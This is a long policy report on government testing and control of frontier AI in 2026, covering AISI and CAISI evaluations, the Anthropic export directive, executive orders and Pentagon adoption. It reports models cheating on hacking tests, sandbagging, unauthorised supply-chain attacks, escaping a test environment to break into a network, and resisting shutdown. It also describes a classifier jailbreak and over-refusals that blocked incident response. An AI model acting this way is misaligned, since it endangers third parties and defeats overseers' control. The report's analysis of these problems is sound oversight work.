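CAISI also spends much of its effort on Chinese models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, and found its general abilities about eight months behind the leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. AISI found that model and another Chinese one, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind at hacking alone. The two bodies also jointly tested a third Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found it behind the leading American models at hacking.

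Such comparisons help officials who want to know whether America is ahead. They also matter for safety, because users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. If the gap stays at four to seven months, defenders have about that long to prepare after a new hacking ability first appears in a closed model and before it is freely available to everyone.

### Deception and loss of control

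Even a weapons test that looks only for misuse can give wrong results if the model cheats, because cheating makes it look more capable than it is. NIST reports that CAISI checked records from a set of 40 hacking exercises and found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up the solution online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. In July 2026 AISI found cheating in all its own hacking evaluations. A model can also hide its abilities, which is called sandbagging and could lead officials to believe that a dangerous model is harmless. AISI has tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

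AISI tests for much more than misuse. In November 2025 it described tests for misalignment in Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. It has since tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a chapter on loss of control and covers simplified tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers. In September 2026 AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software or services that the target relies on.

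CAISI concentrates on misuse. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's latest name, lists among its duties a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The page mentions hidden malicious behaviour only in foreign adversaries' models. CAISI's research on cheating touches on deception, but the centre has no stated duty to find out whether an American model would disobey its operators.

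In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in a small number of its test runs had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. It had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. One of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack that was not part of its task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring runs live and reconsidered how it designs the tests. The NCSC helped, and by the start of October most testing could resume.

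AISI disclosed the failure publicly and then changed its methods, unlike the Atomic Energy Commission after Castle Bravo. The incident also shows that testing for misuse can create a loss-of-control risk. Companies have had the same problem. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

### The changes of name

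Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The tests for sabotage and misalignment all came after the change, so the institute kept working on loss of control. By February 2026 it was also running a £27 million programme with partners to fund alignment research.

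The American change went further. NIST (2025) announced in June that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and make it the AI industry's main point of contact with the government. CAISI remained part of NIST and kept testing models under voluntary agreements. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed this as a continuation of the institute's core mission (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

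Some of the centre's newer duties have little to do with safety. According to NIST, it assesses international competition in AI, opposes "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and works for American dominance of technical standards. The centre therefore promotes American AI and also judges whether that AI is dangerous, which gives it a mild dual mandate. Its current description does not mention alignment, loss of control or fairness.

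The centre officially changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, from CAISI to CAISSI, when the Trump administration adopted the term "super intelligence" for AI. An executive order of 29 September introduced the term, and NASA's page *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024, since updated) now uses it. Most of the centre's published tests carry the name CAISI.

### AI Now's objection

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the British change as soon as the government announced it. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, pointed to AISI's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Khlaaf feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would declare AI systems fit for military use before they were ready. AI Now wanted independent safety testing, separate from partnerships with the industry.

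AISI does not appear to have replied directly, but its later statements suggest what it would say about working with the industry. In September 2025 it credited its results partly to the access that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it, including tools and details of safeguards that were not public. Testers who worked less closely with the companies might have had to attack the models from outside, and might have missed the flaw that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards.

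AISI's record since then addresses only part of the objection. It has published unwelcome findings about companies it works with, such as the unauthorised attacks by GPT-6 Astra, so it has not simply approved whatever they built. But its published tests mostly measure what a model could do for an attacker, or check whether it would misbehave. They do not establish that a model is reliable enough for a particular military job, which was Khlaaf's main concern. A defence ministry could still treat a reassuring result from AISI as proof of that reliability.

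### Access, secrecy and the power to stop a release

Neither AISI nor CAISI is an independent safety authority, and neither can stop a release. If one of them finds something alarming, it can tell the company, advise ministers or publish a warning. AISI has not asked for more power over companies. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and hopes to shape voluntary standards.

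Secrecy makes it hard to judge how well this testing works. The public sees mostly the results that companies and governments choose to release, so successful collaborations are the most likely to appear, and a warning that a company ignored might never become public. There are good reasons to hide a list of nuclear questions or a working jailbreak, but the White House has also withheld rules that contain no obvious weapons secrets. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it. The administration has also moved some of the testing towards the NSA, which the next section covers.

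Voluntary access can also disappear quickly. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That was reasonable if a model could find weaknesses in those systems. But the request shut out the body that does the most public testing for loss of control, a risk that CAISI's remit barely covers.

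In October, the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report that the administration had dropped the request. The interruption had lasted 17 days. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. AISI could do nothing about either refusal. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Parliament would have to pass a law before the institute could demand a model from anyone.

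## Government control over the release of Mythos-class models in 2026

Neither AISI nor CAISI can stop a company from releasing a model. But in June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after releasing them. Officials held the technology back in this case and the company objected, whereas sceptics of national security control expect officials to rush dangerous technology into use.

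### Anthropic's own restriction

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at hacking. Selected organisations could use it through Project Glasswing to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. Models with comparable hacking ability became known as Mythos-class models.

No government had ordered the Mythos restriction. RUSI notes that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, partly over fears of disinformation. The British tests of Mythos Preview suggest that the danger was real, though RUSI notes that some people dismissed the restriction as a publicity stunt. But a voluntary restriction applies only to the company that adopts it, and that company can lift it at any time.

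The announcement changed minds in Washington. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that before the announcement, the Trump administration had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws. That day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government work.

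### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but called off the ceremony. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes him as saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI. The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

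The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up a system with four parts:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, would develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
2. The NSA's director would decide, after consulting other officials, whether a model was capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
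3. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it.
4. The government and the developer would choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

The order counts the government's 30-day preview back from a model's release to trusted partners, so the government could have the model well over a month before the public does. Some news reports incorrectly described the preview as starting 30 days before public release.

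Some officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines, but Tech Policy Press points out that both the May draft and the final order ruled this out. The order's section on previews says that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But a later section leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order.

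The benchmark measures only hacking. A model could fall below the threshold and still disobey its operators or help someone make a biological weapon. The order also calls for rapid deployment of the "best and most secure technology", so officials were not simply trying to slow AI down.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Someone close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

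At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide" (quoted in News Times, 2026) or to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane says the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it cut off all users, including Americans.

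| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposed the licence requirement, and Anthropic disabled both models worldwide |
| 26 June | The department let certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department withdrew the controls on both models |
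| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide |

Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, and computing power for government research.

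### A new use of export law

Under American export law, giving a foreign national controlled technology counts as an export even inside the United States, and is called a "deemed export". The Commerce Department can tell a company privately that a particular export needs a licence, and it has often done so for chip sales to China. But an order this broad was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

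The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

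Both grounds are open to challenge. Customers use Fable 5 over the internet without receiving a copy, and in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 the department treated remote use of software as outside export controls. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests some members thought the department lacked the power. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners everywhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down.

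Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave the department some factual basis for its fears. The legal objections concern whether the department used the right power, and a government could have good reasons to act quickly even if Congress had not yet given it a better power.

### How serious was the flaw?

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

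Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, called the finding narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It said the government had described the evidence only verbally and that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A jailbreak can get the model to answer requests in this margin without getting it to answer dangerous ones, and Anthropic says that is what happened here. A universal jailbreak would be much worse, and nobody had found one for Fable 5.

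Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If these results are right, the technique gave Chinese military intelligence nothing it could not already get from a Chinese model.

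The government may have worried less about the particular vulnerabilities than about future bypasses. Fable 5 had the full abilities of Mythos 5, and only the safeguards kept them from the public. If researchers had got past those safeguards within three days, an intelligence service with more time might find a more serious jailbreak. That risk would have been a reason to investigate quickly, but it is less clear why it required removing Mythos 5, whose users had already been vetted.

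### Did the directive reduce risk?

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. This is an improvement, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Monitoring might catch the attacker first, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to be much use. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

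Anthropic would probably have fixed the technique without an export order, since it already patched weaknesses that government testers reported. The order may have secured broader commitments about future models, and Anthropic had a strong reason to agree to them while its two newest models were offline. The suspension kept foreign spies from using either model through Anthropic for 18 days, but weaker models that could do the same work remained on sale during that time.

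The restrictions also hurt defenders, because Glasswing partners lost their best tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems, some for two weeks and others for longer. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's foreign employees, including any who were safety researchers, could not work with the models until at least 26 June.

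On the public evidence, the directive did little to reduce the risk that prompted it, but it may have helped by strengthening later testing. That judgement relies heavily on Anthropic's account, and Anthropic had a lot of money at stake. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Outsiders could not easily check this. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by deeplearning.ai, reports that several independent organisations had been unable to evaluate Fable 5 fully because it refused some test questions or passed them to a weaker model.

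The government published even less. The public knows the contents of Lutnick's letter mainly because reporters obtained copies. In an August letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five senators still described the original concern as undisclosed.

### Politics as a possible motive

The administration had already quarrelled with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and in February the Pentagon had named the company a supply chain risk. Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). Serving a government's interests does not make a model aligned in this report's sense, because the model can still behave unpredictably.

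In September, Lutnick said that Anthropic had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026). Both phrases describe obedience rather than a repaired safeguard, which would be odd if the problem were purely technical.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June the company restricted it to a small group of partners. OpenAI had stayed on better terms with the administration than Anthropic had, so the request suggests that officials were genuinely worried about powerful models. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its own, and nobody outside the government can tell whether the risks justified that difference.

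### From secret measures to public deadlines

In July, OpenAI models escaped a testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network without being instructed to. According to the senators' letter, the victim had to use a Chinese model to investigate because refusals made leading American models of little use. Filters meant to stop attackers can also block legitimate work to respond to an attack.

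The July incident exposed a gap in the June order and directive, which addressed who got access to a model and when. The models caused harm without a malicious user or a public launch.

The senators, all Democrats, accepted that the government might need to restrict models but called its approach opaque and unpredictable. They asked which standards it used, who made the decisions, how a company could appeal, and how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. Two days later, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was developing secret safety measures with the companies, which hoped to keep their federal contracts.

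Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a hacking benchmark would let developers train models to pass it and might help attackers. Publishing an appeals procedure would carry neither risk, but the White House withheld the whole voluntary framework that month, so the public could not learn even which decisions officials had agreed to make or how they would make them.

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In early December the White House's AI task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. Each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by 31 December (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants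 Until Dec 31*). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The accord covers more than hacking, so it addresses part of what the June order left out. But it is voluntary and sets no penalties for missed deadlines, and a company that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one.

### Who tests models now

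Several agencies share the testing. The June order put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models count as covered, using a benchmark that the Treasury and CISA help to run. CAISI still tests models under its voluntary agreements with companies, and the NSA's AI Security Center works with it on evaluations. The order gave CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only the right to be consulted. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the task force behind the accord.

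Under this arrangement, the NSA has much of the influence but cannot stop a release. Its director can label a model, but the Commerce Department forced one off the market. Commerce is not an independent safety authority either, because its secretary serves the president and the department also promotes American AI.

### Civilian or intelligence control?

OpenAI and others in the industry have argued that a civilian agency should evaluate models, and want CAISI to have a more central role. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this, because a foreign bank or ministry may hesitate to buy a model that an American spy agency has had exclusive access to for a month. The argument still has merit, because CAISI already has agreements with the developers and has tested models for both biological and hacking risks.

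The first argument for involving the NSA is its expertise. Horizon describes the agency as having one of the government's deepest groups of technical cybersecurity experts. Its staff know how foreign services attack, can handle classified intelligence about them and can compare a model's abilities with those of the best human hackers. A companion memorandum, covered in the next section, also asks the agency to help companies secure their data centres.

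Civilian agencies would struggle to take over the NSA's role soon. CISA lost about a third of its staff in a year and had its third acting director by June, and the Treasury had done little work on AI before Mythos. This is a good reason to rely on the NSA's experts for now, but a weaker reason to make the arrangement permanent, since the government could rebuild the civilian agencies.

The NSA's dual mandate is a particular problem with a Mythos-class model. Such a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, and an early preview would let the agency look for them before almost anyone else. The NSA's director also commands US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks. The order requires previews to come with limits on use and disclosure but does not specify those limits. However, it puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for finding and repairing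 software flaws, with the NSA in a supporting role, so the agency would not control every flaw that reached the government.

RUSI objects to the classified criteria and private negotiations as well as to the choice of agency. It thinks they will leave companies exposed, because each has to bargain with the government alone. A company that officials have just called a security risk is in no position to refuse a "voluntary" request. If the standard were published, all the companies could appeal to it.

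RUSI also warns that foreign customers now know they can lose a leading American model overnight. Some may turn to Chinese models, which anyone can download and the US government cannot switch off. That would weaken the controls, because the government can restrict only the models that American companies run. Attackers also don't always need the newest model. In late 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group combined a commercially available model with its own software to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets.

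RUSI prefers the published legal powers of the EU's AI Office, though it admits that companies are reluctant to share information with the office because it is a regulator. The US government may therefore learn more from companies while they want its favour, but it has no published rules to rely on when they don't.

The NSA could design the hacking tests and interpret the results, while a civilian body made the decisions and published its reasons. The NNSA had a similar role in the nuclear classifier, where it supplied expertise but did not take control. The June order nearly reverses this arrangement by giving civilian officials a consultative role and leaving the designation to the NSA.

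### Three bills for a civilian regulator

By December, Congress had three proposals to replace these improvised arrangements with a new regulator in the Commerce Department. All three, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main control |
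|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | A licence before any advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and power to block models that seem unacceptably dangerous |

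The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. The original July bill had Republican sponsors and aimed to replace differing state rules with national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a September Senate draft would also have overridden state laws, in return for giving the federal government power to block unsafe models. The December versions keep that power but no longer override state laws, which may make Republican votes harder to win.

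Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as putting into law what the administration already does. The Act's licence would at least have a basis in statute, whereas in June the administration stretched export rules. Even while protesting against the directive, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process.

The SAFE AI Act is the broadest of the three, and Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest. Evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which could catch problems like OpenAI's in July. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people overseeing the work, which would in effect forbid AI research without human supervision. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed others. The act is also the only one with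 sponsors from both parties, although Maloy is its only Republican sponsor so far.

Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and AISI's tests showed how far models' hacking ability can advance in less time. Emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost at once, but an official who used them early would have neither the new standards nor the embedded evaluators to rely on.

Which department holds these powers could matter as much as the powers themselves. The Commerce Department exists largely to help American business, and the SAFE AI Act gives the decision to block a release to its secretary, a political appointee whom the president can dismiss. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress eventually gave regulation to a separate commission.

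## The Pentagon's drive to adopt AI quickly

In a six-page strategy dated 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a rule that the military should have the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. The strategy is the most direct evidence for the sceptics' claim that security agencies put deployment ahead of safety. By contrast, in June 2026, while the Pentagon was working to this rule, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models.

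### The January strategy

In the strategy (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth told the whole department to become an "AI-first" force and named seven projects to set the pace. One, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help run battles, including the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Another, GenAI.mil, offers leading AI models to three million civilian and military staff. A third aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

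Hegseth told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to measure how quickly each project deployed its systems and report the results every month. The office also had to rank a wider group of AI projects by "speed and impact". Anyone who refused its requests for data had seven days to justify the refusal. Exercises that made no meaningful use of AI could lose funding. Future funding would depend mainly on how much people used a system and how much it helped their mission.

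Hegseth ordered no similar count of errors, accidents or near misses in the public text, though there is also a classified annex. Usage figures would probably show that a tool doesn't work, because people would stop using it, but they are much less likely to show that a popular tool is occasionally badly wrong.

### What "imperfect alignment" could mean

According to the strategy's best-known sentence, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth did not define alignment, and the word could mean at least three things here.

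Most readers take it in the technical sense, as does *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper also quotes the glossary of the Pentagon's AI office, which defines alignment as a measure of whether models "represent human preferences or values". That definition is looser, since a model could have generally decent values and still disobey a commander.

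Hegseth may also have meant agreement between offices. The sentence appears in a paragraph about cycle times and adoption rates, so it could mean that nobody should wait until every office agrees. He uses "aligned" in this sense elsewhere in the strategy, for instance when he wants existing guidance to align with his orders.

The third possibility is political. Under a heading that includes the phrase "Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth rejects models with ideological "tuning" and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. An official who considers alignment training ideological would not mind less of it. Hegseth asked for benchmarks of "model objectivity" within 90 days, but none for whether a model follows orders.

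The technical meaning seems most likely in a document about AI. Read that way, the sentence is less reckless than it sounds, because every existing model is imperfectly aligned and a department that required perfect alignment could use none of them. But Hegseth did not say how imperfectly aligned a model could be, or for which jobs. Carl Walske's 1968 nuclear safety limits gave engineers a specific number to debate, although the limits were hard to verify.

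### The argument from rivals

Hegseth described military AI as a race and wanted to update systems "faster than the enemy can adapt". There is evidence that rivals are pursuing military AI too. CNAS reports that the Chinese military has been looking to build language models into its command and intelligence systems. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites a December 2025 Pentagon report that found China's best models were catching up with American ones. It also cites a press investigation into a proposed exchange in which China would get Russian combat data from Ukraine and Russia would get Chinese AI technology.

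If China's best models are about eight months behind America's, as CAISI estimated for one of them in April 2026, a military that takes a year to install new models gets little advantage from America's lead. This is a good reason to speed up purchasing.

Speed can also save lives directly. In February 1991, a software timing error stopped a Patriot missile battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Engineers had already written a fix, which reached Dhahran the next day. This is a reason to repair known faults quickly, but it does not show that the military should put new systems into use with less testing.

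How much testing is worthwhile depends on what a model is used for, a distinction Hegseth's sentence does not make. For example, a hypothetical model might be useful for six months before a better one replaces it, and have a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault. Another month of testing would give up a sixth of the benefit. If the testing caught half of such faults, it would cut the chance of fielding one by five percentage points. The delay would be worthwhile if a fault would do more than about 3.3 times as much harm as the model's full six months of use would do good. A fault in a program that picks targets could easily do that much harm, but a fault in one that summarises travel rules never would.

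### Waivers and a smaller test office

Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department had to eliminate, along with security approvals, contracting rules and hiring rules. He told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

The board cannot waive acts of Congress, so laws on operational testing still apply. But many of the Pentagon's safety rules are its own, including the system safety standard MIL-STD-882 and the directive on autonomous weapons, and the board appears able to waive both. Some waivers would do no harm, since large organisations accumulate unnecessary rules. The under secretary also has the power to stop projects, and in 2019 the official then in the post stopped a failing missile defence project. However, the under secretary now also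 receives the monthly reports on how fast the AI projects are moving, and Hegseth created no matching board to add missing safeguards.

Hegseth had already weakened the most obvious check on rapid adoption. In May 2025 he cut the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader). Congress had created the office to make sure that bad test results reached lawmakers. Hegseth said a review had found redundant work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year.

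The office kept its legal duties and still reports directly to Congress. Its next annual report still criticised how the Missile Defense Agency designs flight tests. But the office now has half as many staff, while the department is buying software that changes every few months and is harder to test than a missile.

### Commercial models on military networks

In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). In May 2026 it agreed with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks. Anthropic was not among them, because of a contract dispute covered in the next section.

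One of the four companies in 2025 was xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX. Its chatbot, Grok, had praised Hitler in public posts less than a week before the Pentagon announced the contract. CNAS notes that Grok 4, released the same month, also showed a pronounced tendency in tests to ignore instructions and resist being shut down. Later models from OpenAI and Anthropic were more capable than their predecessors and misbehaved less often, so a careful buyer could compare models on their behavior. But Hegseth made delivery within 30 days of release a "primary procurement criterion", which favors companies that deliver quickly, whether or not their models behave well.

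Thirty days may be more workable than it sounds. If companies gave the military's testers the voluntary early access described in the executive order of 2 June, those testers could have two months or more with a new model.

The Pentagon has also continued to adopt AI in less dramatic areas. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that new guidance on AI-assisted programming took effect on 8 September. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), the department started a pilot in October that uses AI to manage classified information, because officials thought the old procedures were endangering its mission.

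There is little public evidence of how well these models perform in use. In a foreword to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' report, Philip Reiner and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI projects, recall that the algorithms failed "exactly where the data is dirtiest", where testing fell short and when the stakes were highest. Hegseth's strategy relies on learning quickly from failures. That works for a tool that drafts memos, because somebody can correct its mistakes, but it works less well in combat, where a mistake may kill someone before it is corrected. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three allied airmen.

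### NSPM-11

President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies on 5 June 2026, a week before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told the agencies and the Pentagon to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" and to remove unnecessary barriers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

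The memorandum replaced National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden signed in October 2024. Biden also wanted faster adoption, but a framework issued with NSM-25 banned some uses of AI, such as taking humans out of the president's decisions on nuclear weapons, and required risk assessments and testing for other high-impact uses. Trump's memorandum cancelled NSM-25's "associated guidance" as well. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says the new text only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

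NSPM-11 is still more careful than the January strategy. It requires every AI system that the agencies adopt to have four qualities:

| Quality | Meaning in the memorandum |
|---|---|
| Reliable | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions |
| Robust | Keeps performing in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use |
| Steerable | Lets people shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues the objectives they set |
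| Controllable | Lets people monitor what it does and correct it |

Steerability is very close to alignment, so Trump required something that Hegseth, on the technical reading, had told the department it could accept in imperfect form. The two texts are compatible if agencies test carefully and buy quickly. But the memorandum sets no threshold for any of the four qualities and gives no independent body the power to reject a system that lacks them. It also defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term, so the public text creates no duty to report an accident. A later policy is supposed to set reporting requirements.

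Under another clause, no company may be able to disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. This would stop a developer from replacing a tested model with an untested one, but it could also delay an urgent repair or keep a dangerous model running after its developer wanted to withdraw it.

### Eleven deadlines

The memorandum gave agencies 90 days for four tasks and 120 days for seven more:

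| Due | Task | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update the directive on autonomous weapons | Assurance |
| 3 September | Issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems | Assurance |
| 3 September | Issue a classified annex | Not public |
| 3 September | Plan for more computing power and an AI test range | Mostly adoption |
| 3 October | Speed up the purchase of new models from several companies | Adoption |
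| 3 October | Help companies protect their models from theft | Security |
| 3 October | Start sharing data and models between agencies | Adoption |
| 3 October | Begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Adoption |
| 3 October | Create a training curriculum | Adoption and assurance |
| 3 October | Write a joint strategy for AI risk management | Assurance |
| 3 October | Submit standard methods for testing AI | Assurance |

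Few of these tasks are sure to produce a public document, so an agency could miss a deadline without outsiders noticing. The autonomous weapons directive is an exception, because the Pentagon published the existing version. The Pentagon missed the September deadline for publishing a new one.

Faster purchasing procedures and standard testing methods were due on the same day, but the testing methods then had to go to White House officials for review. An agency could therefore start buying under the new procedures before it had the new tests. Trump told the intelligence director and the Pentagon, acting through the head of the NSA, to write the tests. He gave the Pentagon's independent test office no role. The NSA has the expertise, but it also uses AI in its own work, so it would be setting the standards for systems it wants.

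### The rules for autonomous weapons

The directive due in September is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called 3000.09. It sets rules for designing, testing and approving weapons that can act on their own, to make failures rarer and less harmful. It does not ban such weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy allows even lethal systems that identify and attack a target without manual human control. The directive requires "human judgment over the use of force", but the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this does not require a human in the loop. A commander might use that judgment to decide where and when to release a weapon, then let the weapon choose the target.

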